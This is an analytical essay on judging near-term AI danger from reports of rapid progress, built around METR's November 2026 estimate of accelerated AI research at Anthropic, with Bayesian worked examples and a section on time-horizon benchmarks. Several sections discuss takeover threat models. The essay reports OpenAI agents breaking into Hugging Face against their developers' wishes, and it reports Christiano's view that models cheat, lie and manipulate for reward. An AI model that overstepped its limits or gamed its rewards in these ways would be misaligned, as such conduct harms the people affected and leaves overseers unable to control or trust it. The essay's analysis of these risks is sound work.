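# Weighing Evidence of Rapid AI Progress When Judging Near-Term Danger

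## What reports of rapid progress are taken to show, and by whom

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly on researchers' tests, and observers disagree about how much danger this implies. Some conclude that AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years. Others accept many of the same results but expect a powerful technology that spreads at an ordinary pace. Much of the disagreement is about what else has to be true, besides rising scores, before a person should expect large-scale harm soon.

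The dispute intensified in November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI systems about twice as fast as before. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research.

### The warnings of November 2026

The magazine Mother Jones collected three stark reactions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wrote, "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all," and said he was "scared, sad, and angry". An intelligence explosion is a very fast rise in AI capability, which might follow if AI systems develop more capable successors that do the same in turn (recursive self-improvement). Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months there would be "a disaster that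 kills very large numbers of people" or the government would be overthrown. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Superintelligence here means AI much better than humans at almost everything. If recursive self-improvement runs its course, she expects the resulting systems to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict".

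Mother Jones reported that even people who fear such outcomes generally think they are a few years away and not inevitable. The three depart from that view to different degrees.

Kokotajlo's line is about capability. The forecast behind it, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which he published with Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), is about when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the best people in the world and no AI. All of them now expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. He is more guarded about harm. In a conversation that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo said he did not think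 everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years. But he did think that misaligned systems, ones whose goals differ from what people intended, would probably be in charge by then unless the companies slow down substantially. His forecast is somewhat sooner than the common view and much more confident.

Christiano's six months are the earliest part of a longer estimate. In lectures that month, Christiano (2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and placed much of that risk beyond the first year. By a takeover he means that AI systems are in control as humans are now, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Three years is close to the consensus, but he departs from it by treating the coming year as dangerous too, and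 he gave Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) figures for that estimate.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, presented superintelligence within a year as a naive extrapolation that applies if the speed-up from AI compounds, and noted that she had not seen the unredacted METR report. She thought the evidence pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including Kokotajlo's group, had projected. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled in February 2026 that her well-known report of the early 2020s centred on the 2050s for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, and that by 2022 she had shortened this to 2040. He put the range of the discussion at that time between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Alexander is himself worried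 about AI, and in June, in *My AI Opinions*, he gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034.

The three warnings should count for less than three separate investigations would, because they all draw on the METR report. Lifland and colleagues named it as the biggest influence on their new dates, and Cotra was commenting on it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano counted it as one of two large updates in two months; the other was how well AI systems performed on research tasks in mathematics and computer science. Cotra works at METR, though not on that project, and is married to Christiano. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence before publication.

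Others read the same report and changed their forecasts less. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel that the evidence did not justify high confidence in a runaway, and his median date for full automation is still 2040. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the worried commentators, thought in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the shift towards earlier dates was in the right direction, but feared that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as a possibility. The forecasts refer to different events, such as full automation and superintelligence, and are easy to confuse.

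| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, to Patel | Full automation of AI research in 2027 | slightly over 50% |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | under 50%, "but not so far under" |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Christiano, to Patel | Superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | about 1 in 3 |
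| Christiano, to Patel | AI takeover within a year | nearer 10% than 1% |
| Erdil, to Patel | Software-driven intelligence explosion within three years | 10–20% |

Only one row concerns harm. The others describe what AI systems might be able to do, and it would take a good deal more argument to show that those abilities would lead to harm.

### Capability, propensity and danger

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. The score is evidence of capability, or what a system can do when people set it up to do its best. Propensity is what a system tends to do without being asked.

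An incident in July 2026 involved both capability and propensity. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in pursuit of what the newsletter Big Technology called "a testing goal". Breaking in took capability, and doing it when their developers didn't want them to was a matter of propensity. A capable, obedient system can still do harm if a criminal directs it to, while an unruly system that can do very little will do little damage.

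Near-term danger here means large-scale harm from AI that could occur within about three years, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The term covers more than takeover, so a person might dismiss Christiano's scenario and still expect near-term danger from people who use AI to attack computer networks. "Worried observers" take rapid capability gains as a sign that catastrophe is possible within a few years, and "sceptical observers" doubt that the gains show this.

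### From a score to a judgement of danger

Five things have to hold before a report of rapid progress supports a judgement of near-term danger.

1. The score is sound: the systems did what the result records, and the tasks test the ability in question.
2. The trend continues or speeds up.
3. The score carries over to real work, where tasks are less tidy than on a test.
4. The ability, together with a disposition to use it, suffices for serious harm. The disposition may belong to the system or to a person using it.
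5. Safeguards and institutions fail to stop the harm.

A person can accept any of these claims and reject the next. A benchmark score may be accurate but come near the end of a trend. Zvi Mowshowitz observed on 19 November that results on a fixed benchmark usually follow an S-curve, because the easy and hard questions in most benchmarks are close in difficulty. Systems soon master nearly all of them, and scores level off even if ability is still growing. Mother Jones mentioned a less technical reason for doubt, which is that the gains of recent years came alongside huge increases in money and computing power, and nobody can be certain that these will continue.

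A continuing trend may not show up in practice. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) described capabilities as advancing quickly and steadily, but also warned that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that do not generalise smoothly to real applications. The two statements are compatible, and quoting only one misrepresents their view.

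Even if AI systems excel at real work, that does not settle whether they would do serious harm. On that question, Christiano relies on how models tend to behave. He argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate to get them, and that far more capable agents on a course like that of the Hugging Face attack could leave humanity unable to recover. Mowshowitz finds the argument plausible but suspects that many people do not believe such an incident could escalate. He also lists some milder possible outcomes, such as a system obtaining its reward and seeking no further control, or being deterred by the risks.

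The last step in Christiano's argument is from a dangerous system to actual damage. He claims that security at the leading companies is too weak to prevent theft, and that their risk assessment is probably too immature to catch trouble early. Someone with more confidence in the companies, or in governments, can accept his earlier claims and still expect people to contain the problem.

Because all five steps must hold, moderate disagreements about each one can compound into a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends with a probability of about 33%, while someone who gives each a 50% chance ends with about 3%, roughly a tenfold difference. Real estimates are more complicated, because one piece of evidence can bear on several steps and harm can occur by more than one route.

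### Where the positions divide

Those who expect an intelligence explosion soon accept all five steps to some degree, but their dates depend mostly on the trend speeding up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this into two claims: that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. He thinks the METR report warrants a strong update on the first claim but only a moderate one on the second, which depends on whether the feedback loop is strong enough to speed up progress even with a fixed supply of computing power. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, does not separate the two claims. He writes of monumental changes that "may well happen within months rather than years", and Christiano's interview moved him further toward this view.

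*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disputes the inference from test scores to real work. In 2025 the two set out their agreements and disagreements with Kokotajlo's group in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They accepted that most existing benchmarks will soon saturate, meaning that systems will match or beat human experts on them and the scores will no longer distinguish between systems. They also accepted that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend. But they hold that the benchmarks have poor construct validity, so a superhuman score on a test of software repairs, for example, does not mean that the system can replace software engineers. They also hold that adoption across the economy will be slow in any case. Kokotajlo's group agreed that there is a gap between scores and usefulness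 but disputed its size. The two sides also differ about safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls other than alignment to help manage AI's effects, while Kokotajlo's group expects those controls to fail as systems become superhuman.

Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in earlier writing that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. The November evidence is therefore directly relevant to their thesis, although a company that improves its systems twice as fast, with people still in charge of the research, is some way short of the recursive self-improvement they had in mind.

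Other sceptics take present capabilities seriously but doubt that runaway progress will follow. Ramez Naam calls these capabilities "impressive" but far below what the forecasts projected. He has compared the forecasts with records of how staff at AI companies use the systems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that AI completes tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI with an 80% success rate, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are more than thirty times higher. Naam acknowledges that the size of the gap would not settle much by itself, because under exponential growth even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, or a delay of perhaps two years if task length doubles every few months. His case therefore rests mainly on a second finding, that task length at OpenAI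 grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Erdil has a similar doubt for a different reason. He questions whether better AI researchers, working with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data, could sustain the loop for many orders of magnitude. The economic commentator Pethokoukis (2026), writing in July about a later scenario from Kokotajlo's group, objected in *Superintelligence soon* to the economic argument. He thought even a reader who accepts the technological argument should find the economic one weak.

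Others doubt the concept behind the measurements. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in an open letter in the autumn of 2026 that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. He described any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and is limited by its need for knowledge that only observation and experiment can provide. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. This answers the objection about a single scale fairly well, but it does less to answer the point about experiments, which might slow down even a very able system. Pinker's argument is also limited, because a system that is brilliant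 at breaking into computers and poor at everything else would fit his description and could still be dangerous.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University and a prominent critic of the short forecasts, dismissed the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) as a work of fiction. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 repeated his verdict in January 2026, in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, when Kokotajlo's group had just postponed its forecast date for superintelligence to about 2034. Marcus's remark predates the November reports and does not address them. In the same article, Henry Papadatos, who directs the AI safety organisation SaferAI, said that the term AGI made sense when AI systems were narrow and means less now that they are fairly general.

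Neither the worried nor the sceptics hold a single set of views. Pinker's objection, if it is right, counts against any single number for what AI can do, and Naam relies on such numbers as much as METR does. Big Technology says the risk of extinction is impossible to quantify and calls recursive self-improvement a research goal, not an inevitability, but it also calls some of what AI systems now do "legitimately scary". Christiano largely agrees with it about the numbers. He told his audience that they are not based on a quantitative model or a comparable set of past events, and that any figure expresses "someone's subjective opinion", and he concludes that people should act at once. Cotra shares the sceptics' complaint about the METR report and has called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Patel brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together expecting a debate, but they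 agreed that a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is not hugely different from a chance above 50%, and that either one calls for a sensible plan. Erdil still thinks it is too early to pause.

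## How far a new result should move a belief

Kokotajlo and Erdil read the same METR report and reached different probabilities of an intelligence explosion. Both may have reasoned well. Under Bayes' rule, how far a result should move someone depends on what they believed beforehand and on how much more probable the result is if the feared outcome is coming than if it isn't.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

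The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, because there is one chance for the hypothesis and nine against it. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

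These numbers are invented for illustration. The hypothesis is that an intelligence explosion will begin within two years, and the evidence is a report that progress at a leading AI company has doubled in speed. Suppose such a report would appear with probability 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3. Someone with a prior of 10% starts at odds of 1 to 9 and moves to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. Someone with a prior of 1% starts at 1 to 99 and moves to 3 to 99, or about 2.9%.

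These two people give the report exactly the same weight, but their probabilities still differ widely. The first person's odds were 11 times the second's before the report and still are. More shared evidence would not change that ratio, although their probabilities would eventually converge. Five independent reports of the same strength would take the first person to 96% and the second to 71%.

People can also dispute the likelihoods. Someone who thinks a company could easily double its pace and then run short of computing power will expect such doublings in many futures without runaway progress. If that person uses 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ratio falls to 1.5. The ratio also depends on the hypothesis being tested. Davidson's strong update on the automation of AI research is consistent with his moderate update on runaway progress, because a speed-up that comes from AI is stronger evidence for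 the first than for the second.

Some striking figures have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so they should barely move a belief. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and a speed-up for one person is not the same as a speed-up for the whole company. Enthusiastic staff would probably give high numbers whether or not runaway AI progress was near.

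### Doubt about the measure

The example so far assumes that the index behind the report tracks real progress. According to Infobae, METR itself warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. Naam similarly complains that benchmarks in general favour tasks that a program can mark as a success or a failure, which leaves out much of the mess of real work.

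Bayes' rule can account for this kind of doubt. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the index misleads, and that a misleading index would produce the report with probability 0.4 whether or not a runaway is coming. The probability of the report is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 if a runaway is coming, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.67, and a prior of 10% rises to only 15.6%.

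Doubt of this kind makes the report weaker evidence of a runaway, but it does not make the report evidence against one. A person who thought the index was worthless would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and should stay at 10%. To go below 10%, that person would need a reason to think the report more likely in a world without a runaway.

### Conservation of expected evidence

If seeing the report should raise a belief, not seeing it should lower that belief. In the original example, with no doubt about the index, the chance of seeing no such report is 0.4 if a runaway is coming and 0.8 if it isn't. The ratio is one half, so a 10% belief that a runaway is coming falls to 5.3%.

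Someone with a prior of 10% should expect the report with probability 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2, which is 24%. They therefore have a 24% chance of ending at 25% and a 76% chance of ending at 5.3%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 10%, so the expected rise and fall cancel exactly.

| Prior | After the report | After the report, with half a chance that the index misleads | If no report appears (index trusted) |
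|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15.6% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

The average of a person's possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal their present belief. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, explains that a small chance of strong evidence one way has to balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. Nobody can therefore design a test that will support their view whatever the result.

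A person can guard against this by stating beforehand what each result would mean. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study of this approach, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, considered several hypothetical test results and estimated how fast progress would accelerate after each. They had to commit to their estimates before anyone knew the actual results.

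In November 2026, shortly after METR's report on Anthropic, OpenAI published its own research with richer data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a metric similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in its rate of progress. To be even-handed, anyone who became more worried after METR's report should have become somewhat less worried after OpenAI's.

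It is harder to say how much less the result should move the belief. A runaway at one company would be enough to create near-term danger, and slow progress at OpenAI is compatible with a runaway at Anthropic. But OpenAI's staff also use AI heavily. If the pace doubles at one company and barely changes at the other, there is more reason to question whether AI caused the doubling or whether the two indexes measure the same thing.

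### Carlsmith's argument about predictable alarm

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to AI in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He noticed that each new model made people more worried, including people who had expected models to improve. If they could foresee both the better model and their fear of it, they should have been worried earlier.

His main example concerns GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. In it, a person is 80% sure GPT-6will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Today, their probability of catastrophe should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

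Carlsmith thinks many people would give a much lower probability of catastrophe because a distant system does not feel real. Today, they might say that a scary-smart GPT-6 would raise their estimate only to 20%, which gives 18% overall. When the system arrives, their estimate is 50%. He illustrates the mistake with a bet. Such a person would agree now to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, but only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. At 20%, the ticket is worth $20, so $30 looks like a good price. Once GPT-6 turns out scary smart, the person values the ticket at $50 but must sell it for $30.

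Conservation of expected evidence also means that a person should never see more than a 1 in *x* chance that their probability of catastrophe will later be *x* times as high. Someone at 10% who saw a 60% chance of later reaching 20% would have an average future belief of at least 12%, which contradicts the 10%. The limit is severe for very low estimates. Carlsmith takes a figure of one in five million from the philosopher David Thorstad and calculates that a person who holds it should see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever rising to 0.2%. The same limit applies in reverse to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, so someone at 99.99% should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

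He found the mistake in his own 2021 estimates. He had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied that, faced with such systems, he would put the chance of getting through safely at about 92%. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

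Carlsmith's argument covers only future beliefs that a person has reason to trust. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that the plane will seem more dangerous once they are on board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk of a crash in advance. Carlsmith tends to trust his future self about AI because that self will have more data, but he calls this a judgement call. A sceptic who expects public alarm to sway their future beliefs could reasonably decide not to trust them.

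Some people can also expect to become more worried without making an error. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat passenger who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will warn that the river is clear. The passenger expects to pass that point without seeing a sign, which will raise the risk to 10%. Someone who thinks that very capable AI is likely, and that it would probably be safe, should likewise expect to grow more worried as it approaches, and then less worried as it proves harmless. But the expected rise is small. A jump from 8% to 50% would need evidence about the size of the waterfall.

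Real people don't carry complete sets of probabilities in their heads. Carlsmith reports that his concern varies from day to day, perhaps because he can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 had risen from around 15% to a bit below 30%, and called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". When his estimate was 15%, he should have seen at most about an even chance of it rising that much. One near-doubling is easily compatible with that limit, but a long series of them would suggest that the early figures were too low.

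For the same reason, seeing a forecaster's dates move both earlier and later is mildly reassuring. Dates that moved only one way for years would need more explanation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published that December by Kokotajlo's group, placed the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his own median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

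If an estimate was simply wrong, Carlsmith thinks it is better to say "oops" and change it than to keep it for the sake of consistency, even when the estimate implied that such a change was almost impossible.

### Results that people had already forecast

A result that someone fully expected should hardly change their beliefs. Under Bayes' rule, evidence to which a person gave probability *p* can multiply their belief in a hypothesis by at most 1/*p*. If they were 80% sure the result would come, it can raise a prior of 10% to at most 12.5%. If they gave it only a 4% chance, it can multiply their belief by at most 25, so it could in principle raise a prior of 1% to 25%.

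Zvi Mowshowitz used this idea against people who changed their minds in November. He thought that major updates after METR's report were "probably good and wise" but showed that the people making them had been wrong before. His own updates were minor. He pointed out that six weeks earlier, the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's calculation from the index gave 1.9, largely because it added data from unreleased models.

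The published numbers support him up to a point. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 figure ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the rise from 1.7 is well within the uncertainty. Anyone who already trusted the earlier figure had little reason to change their forecast by years because of the new one. The study was also a sign of what Anthropic expected. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the company began the process "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate".

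A large update does not by itself prove an earlier mistake. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Kokotajlo had given the developments that followed about a 4% chance, according to Mowshowitz. People with such beliefs should revise them substantially when something they considered improbable happens. Showing a mistake requires showing that the beliefs were unreasonable given the evidence available when they were held.

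In the spring it was reasonable to be unsure whether AI progress was accelerating. Benjamin Todd thought it might be, but wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was "too early to tell". The most striking model, Claude Mythos, was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in computing power might have explained it.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said it believed its models had not sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, a threshold the company had set itself, Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR later compared public and private material and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders who relied on the report were badly informed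 through no fault of their own. Also in August, the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had barely changed and that it felt "somewhat more confident" in them.

The criticism is fairer by October, because the system cards were out by then. But an outside check can justify an update even if it produces no new number. In the worked example, a person who starts at 10% and half distrusts the index moves to 15.6% after hearing the company's own figure. If an independent group then shows that the index is sound, that person should move to 25%, even though the figure is the same. METR removed only some of that doubt, because it worked from Anthropic's data and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Mowshowitz also concedes that, based on public models alone, there was a valid case that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump at Mythos.

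He is probably right about people who had read the system cards, believed them and still changed their forecasts by several years in November. But for people who had relied on the August report, or who distrusted what a company says about itself, much of the change was justified.

### Ten gains by one model

Likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent, given the hypothesis. Suppose a new model improves on ten benchmarks, and each gain alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the gains were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and a prior of 10% would rise to 86.5%. But if one general improvement in the model produced all ten gains, anyone who had seen the first could have predicted the rest. The combined ratio would then stay near 1.5, and the prior would rise only to about 14%.

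Most real cases fall between the two. A reader can judge them by asking how surprising the tenth gain would be, given the other nine, if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. A gain on a coding test adds little evidence after gains on two similar tests, but a gain in running a laboratory experiment might add a lot because it depends on different abilities.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* illustrates both kinds of dependence. Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration on three of the four metrics it examined. The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seemed to be behind all three accelerations, so the agreement is closer to one finding than to three. Epoch also prepared the data for each metric in four ways. This is a good check that the result does not depend on one choice of method, but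 the sixteen analyses use overlapping data, so they provide less evidence than sixteen separate experiments would.

Errors can also have a common source. If Naam is right that benchmarks favour tasks with clear-cut answers, ten benchmarks may all exaggerate progress for the same reason, and an eleventh of the same type won't correct it. News coverage can make one result look like several. A reader who saw METR's estimate in KSL, ETV Bharat and Infobae had still seen only one measurement.

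### When silence is evidence of safety

If finding a problem would raise the probability of danger, then looking and not finding one must lower it. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, and it means that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong as a general rule. How far the probability should fall depends on how likely the search was to find a problem if one existed.

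Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a dangerous tendency, and that investigations never raise false alarms. A clean result from a thorough investigation, which would find such a tendency 90% of the time, lowers the probability to about 1.1%. A clean result from a superficial investigation, which would find it only 10% of the time, lowers the probability to about 9.1%. Investigators could truthfully report "no evidence of danger" in both cases, even though the thorough investigation gives much stronger evidence that the tendency is absent.

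METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which cited a survey about how people used Anthropic's model. METR thought the results gave "little evidence" about the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the wording and framing of the questions, and the known difficulty of getting well-judged answers to such surveys. Reassuring results from such a weak survey should reassure people only slightly.

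By the same reasoning, the absence of an AI catastrophe so far is good evidence that the systems people have already used widely are not catastrophic in ordinary use. It is much weaker evidence about more capable systems, because nearly everyone who fears those systems also expected the earlier ones not to cause a catastrophe.

Worried observers can be too quick to dismiss reassuring results. If they believe dangerous systems would hide their intentions, a clean test is weaker evidence of safety, but it is still some evidence unless the test had no chance of catching such a system. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone say in 2018 that he would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". Carlsmith accepts that some dangers may give little warning, but he objects to counting every alarming result while refusing to count any reassuring one.

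### Where the prior comes from

Bayes' rule doesn't supply a starting probability, and in the worked example the starting probability accounts for most of the disagreement. A common way to choose one is to find a class of similar cases and check how often the event happened in them, which forecasters call an outside view. But AI belongs to many classes at once, and the estimate varies widely depending on which one is used.

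Past technologies are one possible basis for the starting probability. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a normal technology, like electricity, which changed society over decades. Ada Lovelace was already warning against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could do in 1843, about a century before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer. Someone reasoning from this history might put the chance of a runaway in the next hundred years at 25% and spread it evenly, which gives 0.5% for any two-year period. A report with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise that to about 1.5%. The obvious objection to spreading the chance evenly is that investment is now at a record high and systems are improving fast, and most people who think a runaway is possible would expect it to follow a period like this one.

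Others base their prior on past alarms. The failure of every past prediction of the end of the world is a poor reason to give the next one a very low prior, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. Warnings of large but survivable harm are more informative, since both outcomes leave a record. That record is mixed, and it is often hard to tell a false alarm from a danger that people averted because they were warned.

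A third approach puts less weight on history and starts from arguments about intelligence. Humans dominate other animals largely because of their mental abilities, so building something with greater abilities looks dangerous in a way that building a power station does not. This argument can support a high prior, but it draws on only one past case. It also depends on an assumption Pinker rejects, that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising past the human level.

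Recent trends in AI are another source of evidence. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post about METR's earlier work on time horizons (the length of task that AI systems can complete), compares several outside views and finds that only one favours early dates for AGI, and even that one points to around 2050 if the question is framed differently. The post suggests that people rely so heavily on METR's graph because the alternatives don't give them an early date. It also calls the graph one of the few things that had moved its author towards earlier dates.

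If a prior is based on the recent trend, using that trend to update it counts the same evidence twice. If ten years of fast progress are the reason for starting with a 10% probability of near-term danger, those years cannot also justify raising it. Only a departure from the trend can, so a doubling in speed matters more than another year at the old rate.

No rule determines which class is right, and Thorstad doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound at all. Someone who wants a number anyway can divide their confidence among the classes. A person split evenly between a class that gives 1% and one that gives 19% starts at 10%. With the same likelihoods as before, the report raises this person's estimate to 25%, but it raises their confidence in the second class only from 50% to 57.5%. A single report of faster progress is therefore weak evidence about which class is right, and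 two people who disagree about that will mostly still disagree after reading it.

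## What capability tests measure and how they mislead

Most arguments about how fast AI is improving rely on two kinds of number. METR's time horizon is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A capability index combines a system's results on many benchmarks into one score. Both reduce many test runs to a single figure, and researchers' choices can make that figure several times larger or smaller. These choices can make AI look more or less capable than it is.

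### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the length is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

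METR then gives the tasks to an AI model through a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that supplies tools and manages the model's work step by step. Staff adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and people review the runs that look like cheating.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which gives a probability of success for every task length. It can be written as:

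P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is one half. Setting it to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *t* = *h* / 4^(1/b). If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

Those are roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists it with two earlier models, using METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

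| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon grew by four minutes. Someone could truthfully report either a leap or almost no change, depending on which horizon they cited. Readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post about the faster trend, noticed that the two horizons had previously risen together. Some suspected that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

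A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model can do much better on some than on others. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of similar length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

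The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of an existing project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might be much faster; Naam gives an estimate of up to ten times. METR has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic test. The horizon is therefore longer than the jobs a company could actually hand over to an AI agent.

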